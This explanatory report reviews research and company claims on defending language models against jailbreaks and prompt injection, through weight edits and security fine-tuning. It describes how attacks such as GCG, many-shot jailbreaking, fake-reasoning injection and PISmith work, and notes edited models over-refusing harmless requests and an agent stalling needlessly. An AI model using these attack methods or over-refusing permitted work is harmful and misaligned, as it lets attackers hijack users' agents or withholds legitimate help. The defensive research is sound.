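The second factor is the gradient, or how quickly L changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so L changes by roughly −I. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −2. Then I is −1, and setting the weight to zero raises L by about 1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers averaged I over 412 examples and picked the weights with the most negative scores. They set these weights to zero, except for any that were also important for ordinary instructions.

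In control tests, removing the next-ranked weights instead, or random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model, did not reproduce the effect. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech. *From Detection to Refusal* looks mainly at refusal, but it also finds the relevant parts concentrated in a small share of the model. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) used another causal method and also found a sparse set of neurons, near the end of the model, that controls whether it answers or refuses.

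Orgad and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 1 for how willing and useful it was, so their averages are not attack success rates. When they ran GCG against the edited Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 0.002, compared with 0.281 for the original. When they translated requests and added a role-play instruction, it scored 0.001, down from 0.238. The edited Llama was weakest against many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges where the assistant complies. Its score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239, although Qwen2.5 14B's fell from 0.286 to 0.021.

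One test also removed the model's ability to refuse. The edited models then often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. An edit that only strengthened refusal is unlikely to have had this effect. The result suggests that reducing a model's ability to produce harmful content could protect against attacks that get past refusal, at least while the attacker can't retrain the model. The edited models regained most of that ability after fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, so the underlying knowledge was still there.

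The edit also made the models refuse more harmless questions about finance and follow instructions somewhat less well. Some refused almost every request that involved harmful material, even if it only asked them to explain why something was harmful, as a content moderator might. The models could usually give the explanation when the researchers wrote the start of the reply. Orgad and colleagues present the work as insight into how models behave, not as a defence ready for use.

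### Making a model resist plain orders

A related method reduces a model's obedience to one kind of bad instruction, and *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to orders to lie and orders to be sexist. The edit stays in place whatever the prompt contains. A developer could instead tell the model to be honest or fair in the system prompt, but a customer who writes their own system prompt can leave that out.

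For each behaviour, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts about the same material, such as a question with an order to answer falsely and the same question with an order to answer truthfully. The model only has to read these prompts. Each column of a weight matrix multiplies one incoming number, and the researchers measured how large that number was, on average, under the bad orders (b) and under the good ones (g). For lying, the score of a weight W was

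s = |W| × (0.27b − 0.73g)

The score is positive only if the number is more than about 2.7 times as large under bad orders as under good ones. With g at 1, the bracketed term is 0.89 if b is 6 and −0.19 if b is 2. The researchers selected the top 4% of weights in each matrix and shrank them, deleted them or reversed their sign, using whichever strength worked best on a separate set of prompts.

Much of that 4% was padding, since only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights came from numbers that passed the threshold. Editing those alone worked as well on one of the two lying benchmarks. In a related experiment, the researchers found that all such weights were in the matrices that carry the output of attention heads and neurons. Circuit-Based Safety Editing scales up weights in the same matrices.

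The edit for sexism reduced the average share of sexist responses across five models from 57.9% to 24.3%. A system prompt asking for fair answers reduced it to 30.2% on its own, and the two together reduced it to 11.9%, so a developer who controls the system prompt has good reason to use both. Results varied widely between models, however. The combination left 5.2% of responses sexist on Llama 3.1 8B but 34.5% on OLMo 2 1B.

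On one set of instructions to lie, the edit raised the average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 77.4% for a prompt asking for honesty. It also helped when the instruction to lie was hidden in a retrieved document.

Results were mixed in longer conversations. In one test, the conversation already contained a false answer and the user asked again. The edit raised the share of honest answers from 21.4% to 90.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 60.7% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. It made almost no difference on Phi-4-mini, and on Falcon3 3B the share fell from 58.4% to 51.3%. In a separate multi-turn test, the edits chosen for the main results did 14 points worse on average than the best alternative method.

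The edit also makes the model less likely to comply with harmless requests for false statements. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested 150 such requests, which asked the model to write a story in which a character asserts something untrue, play someone who believes it, or reason from a false assumption. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 96.7% of them and the edited model with 68.0%. For role-play alone, the rate fell from 98% to 54%.

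The edited model rarely refused these requests. It usually gave the correct fact or had the character admit to being wrong. For example, a novelist who asks for a speech by a flat-earther might get one in which the speaker concedes that the Earth is round. Counting refusals would not detect this failure. The problem probably arises because some of the sets of bad orders used to build the edits framed the false answer as fiction, and the researchers chose such sets for Llama. Edits built from these sets reduced lying more than edits built from explicit orders to lie, so there may be a trade-off between stopping lies and allowing fiction.

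The edit for lying also reduced general ability. MMLU scores fell by 8.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 3.4 on average across five models. Scores on a test of following simple formatting instructions fell by 6.2 points on average.

### Why resisting a plain order is easier

A model can resist an openly stated order if its training or an edit makes it react to that kind of order. A jailbreak has the same aim but changes the input so that the model no longer reacts as it should. An edit built from openly stated orders targets the parts of the model that are active when it reads one, but a jailbreak may not activate the same parts.

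Five of the six unedited models that Chu and colleagues tested gave safe responses to at least 99% of plain harmful requests, yet GCG succeeded against those five between 23% and 70% of the time. The simpler past-tense jailbreak, which changes little more than the grammar of the request, worked 42% of the time on a model that normally refuses such requests.

Before editing, the models in the study of lying and sexism often obeyed plain orders to lie or be sexist. An edit that makes a model refuse orders to be sexist is useful, but it mainly brings the model closer to how chat models already refuse plain requests for bomb-making instructions. Jailbreaks can still work on models that refuse plain requests.

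Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues partly tested this. They translated the orders to lie into Spanish and Chinese, and in another test followed the order with examples in which the assistant had already lied. The edit mostly still worked, although on two of the five models a prompt asking for honesty worked better than the edit against the translated orders. They describe these as adaptive attacks, but they didn't search for wording that would defeat the edit. Against Circuit-Based Safety Editing, such a search roughly doubled the average attack success rate compared with replaying old attacks.

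## Can changes to the weights stop prompt injection?

The edits described so far change how a model responds to certain kinds of requests, mostly harmful ones, so they probably do little against injected requests that are harmless in themselves. To resist those, the model has to track where each piece of text came from.

### Telling instructions from data

Developers put tags around each part of a chat model's input to mark its role. The main roles are the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, and the output of a tool such as a web browser. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, should obey the user and treat tool output only as information. But the tags are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to give them more weight than the text between them.

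*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares this to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to supply data that the computer would run as a program, and mature defences took about three decades to develop. The analogy is separate from the paper's formal proof.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each role's tags, then trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the activations. Since the words never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When real users' messages were wrapped in tool tags, the classifier rated them 76% to 88% likely to be the user's words and at most 20% likely to be tool output, across four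 open-weight models. The style of the text had more effect than the tag, which the researchers call role confusion.

The researchers also built an attack that adds text imitating a model's private reasoning. In a chat test with 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, while plain requests and standard jailbreaks worked at most 4% of the time. When another model reworded the fake reasoning to change its style but keep its argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones.

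That test involved jailbreaks, because the fake reasoning came from the user. To test prompt injection, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it over 1,000 attempts. The attack worked 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like a user's words, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like them.

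This is a correlation, so role confusion might not be what makes the attacks work. *steering role confusion*, a 2026 follow-up on one of the same models, tested whether it is by adding a "user" direction to the activations of the injected command. The attack success rate rose from almost nothing to nearly 80%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to almost nothing. Random directions served as a control. However, the study made only 50 attempts at each steering strength, and an earlier replication that used different directions found no significant effect. The evidence that role confusion makes the attacks work is therefore promising but not settled.

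If it is right, a model that resists familiar injections may have learned only to recognise their wording, so differently worded injections could still work. A more general defence would have to make the model give more weight to a text's source than to its style.

### Meta SecAlign

Most public evidence on weight-level defences against prompt injection comes from security fine-tuning, and very little comes from targeted edits. StruQ, an early example of security fine-tuning from 2024, adds a new type of message for untrusted data. It fine-tunes the model on simulated injections so that the model follows only instructions outside that message. Like Bradshaw and Capitella's defence, StruQ needs the application to remove any copies of the data markers from incoming text, because an attacker could otherwise use them to fake the end of the data.

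SecAlign, StruQ's successor, shows the model a bad answer as well as a good one. *Meta-SecAlign*, from researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley, applies an improved version of this method to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers released both models' weights and the full training recipe, SecAlign++.

The training set contains 19,157 examples built from a public collection of ordinary instructions. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish. The data supplied with the request should contain only the word "omelette", but it also contains a question about the origins of yoga, taken from elsewhere in the collection. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is about yoga. None of the examples involves an agent using tools or contains wording typical of an attack.

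The training method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Let R(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer y, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. If g is the good answer and b the bad one, training minimises

−log σ(β [log R(g) − log R(b)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the value is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the good answer ten times as likely and the bad answer a tenth as likely, the value falls to about 0.49. Only the gap between the two answers matters, so nothing in the formula directly keeps the model's behaviour on clean inputs the same.

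The first improvement over SecAlign is to put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, instead of all of them at the end. When they were all at the end, the model learned to ignore the last sentence of the last message if that sentence was an instruction. In some agent tasks the last sentence is the user's own request, and the model then produced nothing.

The second improvement is that SecAlign++ takes its training answers from the original, undefended model instead of the old OpenAI model used for SecAlign. The undefended model produces these answers when given either the user's request with clean data or the injected instruction alone. Training on them should change the model's general writing style less.

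Both changes were essential for agents. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking and similar applications, the 70B model completed 84.5% of tasks with both changes and 15.5% when either was missing. The versions missing one change had attack success rates of 0%, which would look excellent without the task completion rates. The researchers conclude that the original SecAlign badly damages usefulness in areas its developers hadn't tested.

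Training on answers from a stronger model did not help either. On SEP, a set of about 9,100 text tasks with planted instructions, an attack that imitated the markers around the data succeeded 97.8% of the time when GPT-5 wrote the training answers and 6.4% of the time when the model was trained on its own answers.

The table gives the main agent results for Llama 3.3 70B as percentages. InjecAgent has about 1,000 cases in which a simulated tool returns data containing an injection. WASP uses 84 attacks to test an agent that navigates websites.

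| Measure | Undefended | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8 | 0.5 |
| WASP attacks that diverted the agent | 20.2 | 1.2 |
| WASP attacks that achieved their full goal | 2.4 | 0 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | 43.4 | 79.5 |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2 | 59.5 |

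Training on recipes and general questions carried over to agents, which is impressive. The evidence from AgentDojo and InjecAgent is stronger than that from WASP, because only two of WASP's 84 attacks achieved their full goal against the undefended model. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, however, the prompts for both models also repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Because both models had this reminder, the fall from 14.7% to 1.9% is due to the training, but the 1.9% reflects the training and the reminder together. The researchers report that tests without the reminder led to the same conclusion.

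They can't explain why the model completed more AgentDojo tasks after training. The other models they tried didn't improve. Qwen3 4B, for example, went from completing 47.4% of the tasks to 42.3%.

The team also ran GCG, the gradient-based search, against its own defence. On 208 text tasks, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended 70B model, 53.9% against SecAlign and 47.3% against Meta SecAlign. An attacker with the weights could still hijack Meta SecAlign on almost half of these tasks. The team tested agents only with attacks fixed in advance.

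### Training a model to match its own clean behaviour

Models often respond to an injection by answering the user's question and then obeying the planted instruction. DPO trains on pairs of one good and one bad answer, and this mixed answer is neither. A training method that scores each answer as a whole can give the mixed answer a low score, but the score doesn't identify which part was wrong.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, score each token separately. They work at UC Berkeley, and two of them, Chen and Wagner, also worked on Meta SecAlign. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer to an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, sees the same input without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The score for a token is

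A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives a token from the correct part of the answer a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The score is about +0.2, so training makes the token slightly more likely. If the student gives the first token of an injected sentence 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is about −6.2, so training makes that token much less likely. The teacher can't follow the injection because its input doesn't include it. The researchers can leave the injection out during training because they planted it themselves, but this isn't possible when the model is in use.

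Peng and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3.6-27B. One was trained with the Meta SecAlign recipe and another with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each answer a single score. The strongest attack was PISmith, which trains a separate language model to write injections, using the victim's replies as feedback. They trained a new attacker against each version and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

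| Attack | Undefended | Meta SecAlign recipe | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 99.4 | 28.9 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| SEP, imitated markers | 99.0 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| SEP, PISmith | 97.9 | 94.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.7 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

The Meta SecAlign recipe barely helped against PISmith, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found when they attacked other published defences. SecOPD's 9.0% is far better and is the strongest result here against an adaptive attack. The attacker was trained against that model and had ten attempts per task, but the researchers acknowledge that another kind of attack might do better.

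The result applies only to text tasks. On AgentDojo, where an injection can make a model call a harmful tool, the researchers used one fixed attack. SecOPD's advantage over the Meta SecAlign recipe was 0.8 percentage points, or about seven or eight of 949 attempts. It is still unknown whether SecOPD resists an attacker trained against it in agent tasks.

SecOPD did little measurable harm to the model's other abilities. The model averaged 88.1% over seven benchmarks both before and after SecOPD, compared with 83.1% after GRPO. But the average does not reflect some odd failures. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved, and in 20 of them the SecOPD version had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

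The training also teaches the model to reason as if the injection weren't there. That could make it harder for a separate monitor to detect attacks by reading the model's reasoning.

An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions found in its data. If a user asks it to change a password, for example, the website may email instructions to enter a code. A model that ignores every instruction in tool output can't finish this task. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found this failure in models defended with other researchers' methods. One model stopped and asked the user for the code, even though the user had told it to complete the task without help and it could have read the code itself.

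Their method starts by having the original model invent small simulated environments, with working tools and a check for whether the task succeeded. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on something it reads in a tool's output. The model solves each task, then writes injections without seeing the user's request. In the second stage, a student copy learns to reproduce the original model's probabilities for every next token on the clean version, whether or not its own input contains an injection. At each position the penalty is

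D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

where q(v) is the original model's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over possible tokens. The penalty is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Unlike DPO, this directly holds the student to its old behaviour on clean inputs. In a comparison with the same data and amount of training, the average penalty on ordinary questions was 29 times as large after DPO as after this method.

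These are the results for Google's Gemma 4 12B, in per cent. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which the text around an injection may also contain instructions that the agent has to follow.

| Version | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
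| RAISED | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, but with SecAlign++ the model could no longer complete about a quarter of the AgentDyn tasks it had completed before. This loss would not show up on a benchmark where every instruction in the data is hostile. The loss also varies by model, since Peng and colleagues found none on AgentDojo when they applied the Meta SecAlign recipe to Qwen.

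Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. One recipe reached 1.1% in their test, but PISmith defeated the same recipe 94.0% of the time on a different model and benchmark. RAISED's 1.0% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

*Erase the Injected Region* (2026) extends the same approach to inputs that include more than text. The teacher model receives the input with the injected region erased, and the student model learns to give the same response to the full input.

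Adaptive tests on agents exist, but they are small. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains a model to use reasoning to stay on the user's task, and tests defences against six adaptive attacks, including PISmith. The attackers see only the model's replies. The test uses 40 cases, deliberately weighted towards tasks where the agent was already vulnerable. Each successful attack therefore raises the measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and even a defence that stopped all 40 attacks could have a true failure rate of about 7%.

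### Changing how the model reads data

Some methods change how the model represents untrusted text, so that it is less likely to follow instructions inside it. DRIP adds a small module that edits the representation of instruction-like words in the data. The module is meant to keep the model from treating these words as commands while preserving their meaning, which the model still needs if the user wants a summary of an email full of requests.

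*ASIDE* (2025) marks every token of the data by rotating its embedding 90 degrees. An embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In two dimensions, the rotation would turn (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which has the same length but points in a new direction. The same word therefore enters the first layer differently depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data, and an attacker who controls only the words can't undo the rotation. ASIDE lowered attack success rates without any training on attacks, but its developers limited it to single exchanges, where it is clear which text is data, while an agent's conversation can run for dozens of turns.

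Like activation steering, two other methods act only while the model runs and leave the stored weights unchanged. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a cache, which attention heads use later. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) finds neurons associated with following instructions and switches them off while the model reads the untrusted text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) edits the cached numbers at chosen attention heads, strengthening higher-priority text and weakening text that conflicts with it.

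*Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* comes closer to a targeted edit. It trains a small addition to the weights on pairs of agent runs, one with an attack and one without. When an injection is present, the addition moves the model's activations back towards the user's task. Training still sets the addition's values, so the method is a form of security fine-tuning.

### How far the results apply to targeted edits

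A fine-tuned change and a targeted edit can have similar mathematical forms. Meta SecAlign's training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns an addition to each chosen matrix. For the 70B model, each addition is a sum of at most 32 terms of the form u vᵀ. ROSI, the edit that strengthens refusal, adds a single term of that form to each matrix it changes. So a compact change to the weights can reduce prompt injection, at least against fixed attacks.

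Finding that change without training is harder. Fine-tuning compares thousands of examples and adjusts many matrices together, whereas someone making a targeted edit must first work out what to change. Two papers offer some guidance. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* finds a distinct activation signal that shows whether a model is carrying out the original task or the injected one. In *IterInject* (2026), blocking attention to injected text in the middle-to-late layers reversed 32% of successful injections, which suggests that those layers matter but don't fully explain why injections succeed.

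Role confusion is a more basic problem. An edit that strengthens refusal can work because harmful and harmless requests already produce different activations. But if an injected command produces nearly the same activations as a real one from the user, an edit that weakens the effect of the first will also weaken the effect of the second. The steering experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew which tokens to steer. A weight edit applies to every token, so it needs some internal signal of where the text came from. Fine-tuning may be able to strengthen that signal, but the existing signal may be too weak for an edit that only amplifies it.

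An edit can get around this by targeting what an instruction asks for. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' edit against lying still helped when the instruction to lie was in a retrieved document, presumably because the edit acts on such instructions wherever they come from. That could protect a user from an attacker who wants the model to give false answers. But the edit offers no obvious protection against injected requests that the model should obey when they come from the user.

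Some limits apply to both fine-tuning and targeted edits. *PIArena* (2026) points out that an attacker who wants a wrong answer can put false information in a document. The document then contains no instruction for the model to ignore, so separating instructions from data wouldn't help, even if the model did it perfectly.

Attacks on a single model trained with the Meta SecAlign recipe succeeded 5.5% or 94.0% of the time, depending on the attack, and we can't infer from either figure how well a targeted edit would work.

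## What have companies reported, and what do their figures show?

Hirundo, an Israeli company founded in 2023, sells model edits meant to stop prompt injection. It calls its method machine unlearning and says the edited model forgets the behaviour that makes attacks work. Its best-documented case is an edited version of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google. *Hirundo achieves superior security hardening against adversarial vulnerabilities with Gemma 4*, from Google DeepMind's showcase of products built on Gemma, reports that the edit cut successful attacks by 74.47%, leaving an attack success rate of 4.78%.

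Hirundo describes the method only in outline. In the press release for its first funding round, Hirundo (2025) said it locates the "directions" in a model that are most prone to manipulation and removes them. This resembles the experiments in which erasing one direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing. In March 2026 Hirundo said it combines "Data Influence analysis" with "Vector & Weight Editing", and that an edit takes 17 minutes on recent NVIDIA hardware. Hirundo gives no formula in these press releases and doesn't say which layers or how many weights the edit changes. If the description is accurate, the method is one of the very few targeted edits that anyone has tried against prompt injection.

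In its May 2026 press release on Gemma 4, Hirundo acknowledges that the behaviours it wants to remove are usually tied to following instructions, which is the main difficulty, but says its edit preserved general instruction-following. Its chief scientist, Oded Shmueli, argues that an edit is more durable and precise than a filter because the vulnerability "lives in the weights". But everything a model does depends on its weights, and the harder question is whether obeying an attacker depends on different weights from obeying a user. The research on role confusion suggests that the two overlap a great deal.

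### The arithmetic of the Gemma 4 result

A reduction of 74.47% leaves 25.53% of the original successes, so the success rate before the edit was

4.78% ÷ 0.2553 ≈ 18.7%

Roughly 19 of every 100 attacks worked on the original model and 5 on the edited one, an absolute reduction of about 14 percentage points.

Neither company gives the number of attacks, but it was probably 251. Hirundo used PurpleLlama CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests from Meta. Forg3t Protocol, a rival company that has edited the same Gemma model, says the collection's injection test has 251 prompts. If Hirundo ran each prompt once, 47 successes before the edit and 12 after it would give rates of 18.7% and 4.78%, and a reduction of 35 ÷ 47, or 74.47%. Both published figures match to the last digit. The edit therefore probably stopped 35 prompts from working.

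Twelve prompts would still work, and an attacker could find them all by trying every prompt on the publicly available list they come from.

Both companies emphasise that the edited model did better than much larger ones. They give exact rates only for the edited Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp. The other rates in this table follow from the ratios they report.

| Model | Size (billions of weights) | Attack success rate |
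|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, edited | 4 | 4.78% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, original | 4 | about 18.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | more than 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | about 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 685 | 73.33% |

The original Gemma already did far better than the two largest models. The rate for Hirundo's edited version is 68.6 points below DeepSeek's, but the original's was already 54.6 points below. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is more favourable to the edit, because the original Gemma may have been no better than that model.

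Google DeepMind concludes that scale alone offers little protection. The figures are consistent with that, but they can't isolate the effect of size because the models come from four developers who trained them differently.

Some of the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The companies say that DeepSeek's rate is 15.6 times the edited Gemma's, but 73.33 divided by 4.78 is 15.3. (Dividing by 4.7 gives 15.6, so someone may have dropped a digit.) No whole number of successes out of 251 gives 73.33% either; the nearest, 184, gives 73.31%. Perhaps the judge failed to score some of DeepSeek's responses, or Hirundo tested it on a different number of prompts. These small discrepancies make it harder to be sure that every model was scored on the same prompts.

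### What is public about the test

The table sets out what an outsider can learn from Google DeepMind's page and Hirundo's May press release.

| Detail | Public information |
|---|---|
| Attack suite | PurpleLlama CyberSecEval, a public collection |
| Number of attempts | No figure, though 251 fits the results |
| Judge | No information |
| Prompts used to build the edit | No information |
| Performance on ordinary tasks | Names of seven benchmarks, no scores |
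| Edited weights | An address on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
| Adaptive attack | No report of one |
| Test by an outsider | No report of one |

The most serious omission is probably which prompts Hirundo used to build the edit. In 2025 the company said that it uses "industry accepted benchmarks" to identify how an unwanted behaviour appears in a model, then steers the model away from it. If it chose which weights to edit using the same CyberSecEval prompts that it used for the final score, the 4.78% partly measures how well the edit fits those prompts, and new, similar prompts might succeed more often. If it used different prompts for the two steps, the result is considerably stronger. Meta SecAlign avoids this doubt because it was trained on simple text tasks and tested on agents.

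The judge and the settings can also change the result a lot. Forg3t Protocol tested the unedited Gemma 4 E4B and measured an attack success rate of 12.749%, or 32 prompts out of 251, while Hirundo's figures imply 47. The two companies apparently gave the same prompts to the same model, but their counts differ by 15, nearly half the number of attacks that Hirundo's edit stopped. They may have used different judges, or one may have let the model reason before answering. A fall from 32 successes to 12 would be a reduction of 62.5%, but Forg3t Protocol's set-up might also have given a different count for the edited model, so this doesn't correct Hirundo's figure.

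Forg3t Protocol reports that one of the 251 prompts worked on its own edited Gemma, and it compares this rate of 0.398% with Hirundo's 4.78%. The companies' starting rates differ, which makes this a poor comparison for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give. Forg3t Protocol took Hirundo's figure from Hirundo's publicity because access to the weights was restricted at the time. It also has a product to promote. Its instructions for rescoring the responses specify a judge model with half a billion weights, which may be too small to judge reliably. Forg3t Protocol also reports that insecure code suggestions fell from 4.854% to zero over 1,916 prompts. A model could do this by writing less code, and the company gives no general coding score that would rule this out.

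It is also unclear what kind of attack Hirundo's edit resists. Google DeepMind describes prompt injection as manipulating inputs to override a model's system instructions, and also calls these attacks jailbreaks. That description includes direct injection, so one can't tell from a single overall rate how well the edited model handles a command planted in an email. Neither company reports attacking an agent that uses tools, where an injection can do the most damage.

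Google DeepMind says that the edit preserved performance on benchmarks including AIME25 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Hirundo says there was "no measurable degradation", but without the scores, readers can't tell how big a loss would have counted as measurable. IFBench is the most relevant of the seven benchmarks because it tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the ability the edit seems most likely to damage. None of the seven tests over-refusal, and ASGuard's results showed that a model can keep its scores on ordinary benchmarks and still refuse many more harmless requests.

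Google DeepMind attributes the testing to Hirundo and reports none of its own, although Hirundo says in its press release that the Google DeepMind feature "validates" its approach. A May 2026 trade briefing from Tech Jack Solutions, *Hirundo's 4B Gemma 4 Variant Claims Prompt Injection Resistance Beyond 685B Models*, pointed out that inclusion in the showcase isn't a technical evaluation. At that time, Tech Jack Solutions knew of no technical paper on the edit and no outside test.

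Still, Hirundo's claim is easier to check than many companies' claims, because Google publishes the original weights and Hirundo has put the edited ones on Hugging Face. Anyone who obtains both can run the same attacks on each model, or search for new attacks against the edited one, without relying on Hirundo's description of the method.

### Hirundo's earlier claims

Hirundo has reported large reductions on other models too. In June 2025 it claimed 85% fewer successful prompt injections on a Llama model, without saying which version. In March 2026 it reported reductions of 90.8% on Gemma 3 12B and 60% on GPT-OSS, again using PurpleLlama. It said Gemma's scores on ordinary benchmarks rose 0.4% on average.

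These are all relative reductions, and Hirundo's announcements don't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell whether the edit worked better on Gemma 3 than on GPT-OSS in a way that matters to users. The results do suggest that Hirundo can repeatedly lower the rates it measures on a public set of attacks, across models from at least three developers.

The March press release also calls NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator, which is software that runs benchmarks, an "independent, automated measurement layer". Using it makes a test easier for others to repeat and may prevent some scoring mistakes. But Hirundo ran the software itself, on models it had edited.

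### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI reports lower failure rates than Hirundo does, and it gets them by training. Its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT and has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. 鲍's Chinese news article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* gives the main results. Sol's robustness was 99.99% in tests that cover direct injection and check whether the model keeps to higher-priority instructions, and 97.13% against indirect injection. Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%.

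Sol failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks but about once in 35 indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, argues that the indirect score matters more to anyone building agents, because agents constantly read material from strangers. That seems right, since an assistant that processes hundreds of web pages a day could meet many attacks. A failure rate of 2.87% wouldn't be reassuring if an attacker could plant dozens of them.

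OpenAI built this resistance with the help of GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. It used prompt injections generated by GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, the previous generation, which became "highly resistant to GPT‑Red's attacks". OpenAI reportedly also used GPT-Red and adversarial training, which means training on attacks, for the GPT-6 models. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained both models with methods similar to those for its larger model, GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't describe locating and editing particular weights, so its figures are evidence of what a large company can achieve with training and don't support the claim that a targeted edit could do the same.

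The scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and testing. A model trained against GPT-Red should resist it, but a different attacker might find an attack that GPT-Red never generates. GPT-Red can write new attacks, however, so it is a more demanding test than a public list of 251 prompts. How demanding depends partly on whether OpenAI kept training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-6 models.

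Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 is difficult for a similar reason. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same tests for GPT-6, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter for Sol but rose from 2.94% to 4.20% for Luna. OpenAI may well have made the test harder in between, in which case neither change means much.

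The safety report also covers jailbreaks that adapt over several turns of conversation. OpenAI tested these at several levels of attacker effort, which is more informative than a single rate. According to 鲍, both GPT-6 models resisted them better than GPT-5.6 Sol did at every level.

OpenAI also noticed a side effect in some of its other safety tests, where the models mistook an obstacle that was part of the test for a prompt injection. This resembles over-refusal, and an attack success rate doesn't measure it.

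### The test that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest figure from any of these companies, zero, in a test of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, Claude Code acts without asking the user to approve each step. A separate classifier checks each action before it happens, and other detectors scan the material the agent reads for planted instructions. Auto mode therefore sits mostly outside the model and isn't a weight-level defence.

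Anthropic hired another company, Trajectory Labs, to run the test. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios containing indirect injections, didn't show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which has its own automatic reviewer.

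| Agent | Automatic review | Attack success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | On | 0.00% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code | Off | 0.09% on average | about 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex | On | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex | Off | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

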